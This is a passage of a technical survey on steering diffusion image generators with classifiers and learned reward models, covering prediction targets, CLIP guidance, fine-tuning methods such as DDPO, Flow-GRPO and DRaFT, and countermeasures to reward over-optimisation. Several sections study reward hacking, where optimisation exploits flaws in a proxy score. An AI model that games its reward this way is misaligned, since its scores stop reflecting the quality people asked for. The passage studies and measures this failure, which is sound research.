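A diffusion model that makes better early estimates can avoid blurry inputs with less computation. *ExpertGen* (Shi and Fu, 2025) guides face generation with a consistency model, a network trained to go directly from any noise level to a finished image. After 30% of the steps, the consistency model's estimates were about as good as an ordinary latent model's after 70%. *ExpertGen* also turns on the scorer only after the layout has formed, and limits the size of each value in the gradient. With Stable Diffusion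 1.5, that limit raised a measure of face quality from 3.711 to 4.387, while the share of images with the requested attribute rose from 78.5% to 80.8%.

They then checked whether the images resembled the target or only scored well on the guiding network. In a task that required a particular person's face, the average similarity to that person was 0.594 on the guiding network, and 0.473 and 0.516 on two face recognisers trained independently of it. Images made from a text description alone scored 0.02 or less on all three. Similarities from different networks are not strictly comparable, but each independent recogniser showed more than 80% of the gain measured by the guiding network. Most of the improvement was therefore real likeness, and a smaller part appeared only in the guiding network's score.

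### What the diffusion network predicts

The clean-image estimate also depends on what the diffusion network was trained to predict. The networks described so far predict the noise, and the sampler works out the clean image from it. Others predict the clean image directly, or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. Lee and Lee compared all three in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026).

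Their models mix image and noise in a straight line. Let $u$ be the weight of the noise, so that $u=0$ is the clean image and $u=1$ is pure noise (in their own notation, $u$ is $1-t$, and time runs the other way):

$$x_u = (1-u)\,x_0+u\,\epsilon$$

Solving for $x_0$ multiplies an error in the predicted noise by $u/(1-u)$ and an error in the predicted velocity by $u$. If the network predicts the clean image directly, its error is unchanged.

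To test the effect on guidance, Lee and Lee trained identical small networks on points along two crossed lines, embedded in up to 512 dimensions. The table gives the share of guided samples that stayed close to the lines in 512 dimensions. About 95% of real data would meet the same criterion.

| Network predicts | Error multiplied by | At $u=0.9$ | Samples near the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1 | 1 | 93.3% |
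| Velocity | $u$ | 0.9 | 21.5% |
| Noise | $u/(1-u)$ | 9 | 0.5% |

The multiplier alone can't explain these results, because velocity has a slightly smaller multiplier than the clean image and still did much worse. The networks also make errors of different sizes. The clean data vary along only one dimension at a time, while noise varies along all 512, and so does velocity because it contains noise. Lee and Lee draw on earlier work to argue that predicting the noise gets harder as dimensions are added, but predicting the clean data doesn't necessarily get harder.

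For real images, they guided ImageNet models toward 143 bird species, using one classifier to supply the gradient and another to judge the results. They also measured Child FID, which is the FID against real photographs of the target species. This showed differences between models that accuracy alone would have missed. When the judge accepted about 26.6% of each model's images, Child FID was 32.9 for JiT-H, which predicts the clean image, 34.7 for SiT, which predicts velocity, and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts noise.

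The prediction target also affected how strong guidance could be before it made results worse. For PixelFlow, another velocity model, Child FID improved from 44.1 without guidance to 36.2, then worsened to 47.7 as guidance grew stronger. JiT-H's Child FID kept improving, reaching 30.6. Strong guidance raised DiT's accuracy to 29.6%, above JiT-H's 26.0%, but it also raised DiT's FID against ImageNet as a whole to 2.6 times its unguided value.

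Lee and Lee interpret DiT's results to mean that guidance satisfied the classifier without producing a natural range of birds. The images repeated similar poses and dark backgrounds, which fits a loss of variety at least as well as it fits adversarial patterns, and FID penalises both.

The difference between DiT and JiT-H was similar but smaller when CLIP's image encoder guided the style of a picture. At the strongest setting, the original subject was still recognisable in 1.5% of DiT's images, down from 89%. JiT-H matched the style about as well and kept the original subject recognisable in 49.5% of its images.

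The prediction target is probably not the whole explanation. JiT-H is larger than DiT and works on pixels, while DiT works on latents, and Lee and Lee acknowledge that no single comparison isolates the target. DiT and SiT are the closest match, since they share an architecture and training data, and they differ by 3.4 points. Anyone who already has a noise-predicting model would also have to replace it to use this remedy.

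### Errors that survive a better gradient

All these methods make it harder to raise the score with meaningless changes, but they largely don't change how the scorer ranks meaningful pictures. Shi and Fu found that guiding toward "blonde hair" often produced women, because the scorer had learned to associate the two. In their ImageNet comparison of five methods, Shen and colleagues found that none could reliably place one object to the left of another or below it, and they attribute this failure to CLIP.

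Better sampling can make such errors more consistent. Suppose a correct picture has a cosine of 0.29 with the prompt and a wrong one has 0.30, both are equally plausible to the diffusion model, and both keep their scores under every transformation. With CLIP's factor of 100 and a guidance scale of 2, the wrong picture is about seven times as probable as the right one in the target distribution. A sampler that reached this distribution exactly would avoid speckle and overshooting, but it would produce the wrong picture about seven times out of eight.

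## Learned reward models as guides in current image generators

CLIP itself seldom guides text-to-image generation now, but scorers derived from it do. Researchers ask people to choose between images and train a network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then steer or retrain an image generator to raise the reward model's output, called the reward.

### Training a scorer on human choices

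Each training example consists of two images for the same prompt $c$ and a person's choice between them. The reward model gives each image a number $r(x,c)$. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the usual formula for the probability that image $A$ beats image $B$:

$$P(A\succ B\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(A,c)}}{e^{r(A,c)}+e^{r(B,c)}}$$

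Training raises this probability for the choices people made. The probability comes from the same softmax used in CLIP's training, applied to two images instead of a whole batch. If one image's reward is 1 higher than the other's, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a single reward means little on its own.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes three common scorers, and *ImageReward* (2023) introduces a fourth. OpenCLIP-H is a large CLIP model trained on LAION's public data, and BLIP is another image–text model.

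| Scorer | Starting network | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP-H | Choices between images from many generators |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP-H | Choices by users of a web app |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP's image encoder | Ratings from 1 to 10, without the prompt |

HPSv2 and PickScore still compare an image's vector with the prompt's, as CLIP does. Preference training changes the vectors but not the calculation.

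Learned reward models can miss visible artefacts. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with visible artefacts. Guessing would favour the sound image in 50% of pairs. Counting ties as half, ImageReward favoured it in 68%, HPSv2 in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%.

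### How hard each use presses on the reward

The mildest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which generates $N$ images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. No gradient reaches the pixels, so every candidate is an ordinary output of the generator. The selected image may still be one that the reward model overrates, but selection can't make any image more than $N$ times as likely as before. With 16 candidates, an image that the generator produces once in a million attempts is selected at most 16 times in a million. By contrast, the exponential reweighting behind guidance can favour an image by a factor of thousands.

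Gradient guidance can use the learned reward $r$ in place of CLIP's similarity. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with PickScore on a prompt for a cockatoo wearing sunglasses. Weak guidance hardly changed the image, and stronger guidance added increasingly obvious artefacts, which they attribute to adversarial gradients.

The problem also occurs in newer generators. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) guided FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, toward a higher ImageReward score for a picture of an Indian market. Plain guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest of the image washed out. The same paper also tested a simple colour formula as the reward: average blue minus the average of red and green. Images guided this way turned blue but lost the artist or the candles that the prompt described. The formula has no hidden weaknesses that a gradient could exploit, so pushing too hard on an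 accurate score can also produce a bad image. A damped version of guidance kept both the artist and the candlelight.

Fine-tuning optimizes against the reward model most strongly because it searches for the longest. It changes the generator's weights so that later images score higher without any guidance. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high rewards more probable. DDPO needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient.

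Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought a related method to flow matching models, which predict velocity and usually sample without fresh noise. Flow-GRPO first adds noise to the sampler, so that one prompt yields a varied group of images. It then compares each image's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes images with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a narrow spread of rewards affect training as much as a wide one. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 produce the same $A_i$ values as rewards of 0.398, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.402, even if the reward model can't reliably rank images that close together.

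DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, backpropagates the reward through the sampling process to train a small set of extra weights (LoRA). Backpropagating through only the last of 50 sampling steps was the most compute-efficient. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A full training run made 10,000 updates with 16 images each, so the generator was trained on reward gradients from about 160,000 images, whereas guidance applies perhaps 50 gradient updates to a single sample.

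Methods that don't use the reward's gradient should have more trouble finding faint pixel patterns that raise the score. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) makes this argument for a gradient-free way of guiding samples. But reinforcement learning can still find visible exploits, because it can generate them by chance and then reinforce them.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

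Reward over-optimisation, called reward hacking in many papers, means optimising a learned score so far that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The standard measurements of it come from language models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality required far more judgements than people could affordably supply. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

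The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. With $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gold reward followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}N,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

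The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. The divergence for this method is exactly $\log N-(N-1)/N$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold reward would peak at about 1,400 candidates and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Sixteen candidates would be well short of the peak.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same result, so divergence can't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize the proxy. At equal proxy rewards the two methods were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

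Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for high noise, so on average only half of the proxy's gain comes from the gold reward. But the gold reward still keeps rising, however far optimisation goes. For it to fall, the errors must grow or change character in the region that optimisation reaches. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes such a process in image generators, where reinforcement learning moves the outputs away from the images in the reward model's training data and its scores become unreliable.

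Gao and colleagues used a network as their gold standard, so their curves show disagreement between models rather than between a model and people. Their coefficients also don't apply to images.

### What over-optimised image generators produce

Clark and colleagues used HPSv2 to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising its average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354. The newer Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.277 without such training, so fine-tuning raised the score far more than switching to the newer model would have. Probably not all of that gain reflects better image quality, especially since Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 generally encourages colourful, less photorealistic pictures. When they trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain, although both scorers start from OpenCLIP-H.

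The run on the aesthetic predictor showed a different failure. The pictures improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images.

Flow-GRPO gives the clearest numbers on held-out measures, which are scores not used in training. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The second checks whether requested lettering is correct, and the third is PickScore. The scores in the last three columns come from a separate set of prompts. DeQA is a learned measure of image quality.

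| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Lettering | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
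| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

Without the penalty that limits how far the model moves from the original, training on GenEval nearly halved ImageReward and sharply reduced DeQA. Training on PickScore lowered neither score, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly the same picture. An average of single-image scores can't measure this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues also suspect that PickScore overlaps with the held-out measures.

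*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that optimising PickScore tends to lower image quality. Its own training method, which uses an adversarial reward, won 70% of image-quality comparisons with Flow-GRPO when both used PickScore.

Hong and colleagues describe the visible signs of reward exploitation in most detail. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, so their results are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion. With HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, but accuracy on objects and their arrangement fell, and the images became vivid and oversaturated. The measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With an object detector as the reward, the model produced simpler scenes centred on the named objects, and the quality and preference scores fell.

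Structural faults appeared under every reward tested, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. The earlier tests of reward models suggest a possible cause, since a scorer that can't reliably distinguish sound images from faulty ones doesn't discourage the faults. However, all the trained models scored higher for realism than the original Janus-Pro on WISE, a separate benchmark, so the faults don't show that training made the images worse on balance.

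### Penalising distance from the original model

The most common countermeasure subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator. With $p$ for the original distribution of images, $\pi$ for the new one and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x,c)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

To find the best $\pi$, define $q(x)=\frac1Z\,p(x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $p=Zq\,e^{-r/\beta}$ into the divergence cancels the average reward and leaves

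$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=q$. The best generator is therefore the original one reweighted by an exponentiated score. CLIP guidance targets this same distribution when $s=1/\beta$, so a stronger penalty corresponds to a lower guidance scale.

Studies of the penalty have produced conflicting results. In Flow-GRPO, it preserved image quality at the same GenEval score, although training took longer and occasional prompts still produced hacked images. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where the penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not improve it at a given divergence. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Clark and colleagues got better results by shrinking the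 LoRA weights after training than by using a penalty or stopping early.

Flow-GRPO applies the penalty throughout denoising and tunes its strength to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, whereas Clark and colleagues computed theirs only at the last step.

Even the right objective may not prevent a loss of variety. Suppose the target $q$ has ten equally probable kinds of image and the fine-tuned model produces only one. The divergence from $q$ is then $\log 10$, or about 2.3, so losing nine-tenths of the variety adds a penalty of only $2.3\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, this puts little pressure on training to recover the missing kinds. *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) attributes the low diversity of fine-tuned models to this property of the divergence. In its tests, a model fine-tuned by backpropagation over-optimised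 the reward even with the divergence penalty.

### Stopping early and combining rewards

Early stopping keeps a version of the generator from before the true reward falls. Detecting that fall requires a second measure, and the right stopping point can differ between prompts. In a test of DDPO with ImageReward as the training reward, the held-out aesthetic score fell within 25,000 reward queries for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping avoids the collapse without addressing its causes.

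Combining rewards helps when their errors differ. Hong and colleagues trained with HPSv2 and the object detector together and got steadier, more moderate improvements. The images still looked oversaturated because training continued to favour gains in HPSv2. The structural faults also remained because neither scorer detected them.

Scoring realism directly did more to improve it. Hong and colleagues asked an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts and used the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They adjusted only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. This scorer preferred the image without artefacts in 80% of their test pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

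Two attempts by Clark and colleagues to prevent collapse were less successful. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in part of the aesthetic predictor did not stop it. Rewarding differences between images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead makes the reward less sensitive to small changes in both the image and the reward model's weights, much as robust scorers do for guidance. It reports less reward hacking.

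### Reward models for noisy images

A preference-trained reward model expects a finished image, so guidance has the same difficulty with it as with public CLIP. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate guidance network $h(x_t,c,t)$, which takes the noisy image, the prompt and the step number. During training it sees a noisy version of an image and learns to predict the exponentiated reward of the clean one:

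$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(h(x_t,c,t)-e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}\big)^2\Big]$$

A perfect network would output the average $\mathbb E[e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}\mid x_t,c]$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the exact guidance term given earlier. Training $h$ requires only the reward model's values, so the reward model doesn't need a usable gradient.

The exponential can make this hard to learn. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the network must predict values between 1 and about 22,000, and a few high-reward images dominate the loss. Ouyang and colleagues added a second loss to reduce adversarial gradients. It matches the guided gradient to the one that preferred images would produce.

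They report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models with at least 60% less compute. These generators make an image in one step and the guidance network receives only pure noise, so the result doesn't test guidance at the intermediate noise levels, where noised CLIP had to work.

### Sampling with several candidates

Kim and colleagues tried to sample from the exponential target without any retraining. Their method, DAS, denoises several candidates at once.

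1. Estimate the finished image from each candidate and compute its reward.
2. Move each candidate by an ordinary guided step, adding fresh noise.
3. Give each result a weight. The weight rises with the gain in estimated reward and falls if the step was improbable for the unguided diffusion model.
4. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of candidates in proportion to them, so that good ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

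A candidate that moved far for little extra reward therefore tends to be dropped. Ordinary guidance has no such check on whether the gain the gradient predicted actually occurred.

DAS also weakens the reward early in sampling, when the estimates are worst. After $k$ steps, it multiplies the reward by

$$\lambda=(1+\gamma)^k-1$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\gamma=0.008$, this factor is about 0.43 after 45 steps and reaches 1 after about 90. Weakening the reward mattered a lot. Without it, sampling with even 32 candidates over-optimised the aesthetic score and gave low ImageReward scores. With it, four or eight candidates scored well on both.

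In a harder test, each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute for it. DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77, and a fine-tuning method, SEIKO, reached 6.88. On ImageReward, which neither had optimised, DAS scored 1.25 and SEIKO −0.31. The average perceptual distance between images was 0.66 for DAS and 0.51 for SEIKO. This is good evidence that DAS lost much less ImageReward score and image variety in reaching a similar aesthetic score. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor start from different networks, so this check is more independent than comparing HPSv2 with PickScore.

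However, the title's claim of no over-optimisation is too strong. Kim and colleagues prove that DAS approaches the exponential target as the number of candidates grows, but that target includes the learned reward and all its mistakes.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) searches over the vectors for the empty caption in classifier-free guidance. It argues that searching over pixels or latents makes it easy to satisfy the reward with meaningless noise. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) searches during sampling for varied, high-reward images and then trains the generator on them.

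### Where the parallel with CLIP guidance fails

The diffusion model stays fixed during guidance, so an exploit lasts only if the model's corrections don't remove it. Fine-tuning instead teaches the generator itself to produce the exploit, and only the penalty or stopping early limits this.

Fine-tuning avoids one weakness of training-free guidance, because DRaFT has the reward model score finished images rather than blurry averages. The exploits may also be easier to see than the faint patterns found by searching over pixels. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would classify its mice as cats, the animals kept their mouse shape but gained cat-like textures.

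The effects of fine-tuning also spread beyond the training prompts. Clark and colleagues trained on 45 animal names, and the resulting style carried over to other subjects. After larger runs, the generator sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A fine-tuned generator applies the same bias to every user's prompt, while guidance affects only the sample being generated, and a user who gets a bad one can lower the guidance scale and try again.

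Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1 restores some of that control, because it moves the generator smoothly between its original and fine-tuned behaviour. But the fine-tuning still applies to only one generator, and a new version needs a new training run. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid this retraining by using pairs of trained checkpoints from weaker models to guide a stronger one during sampling.
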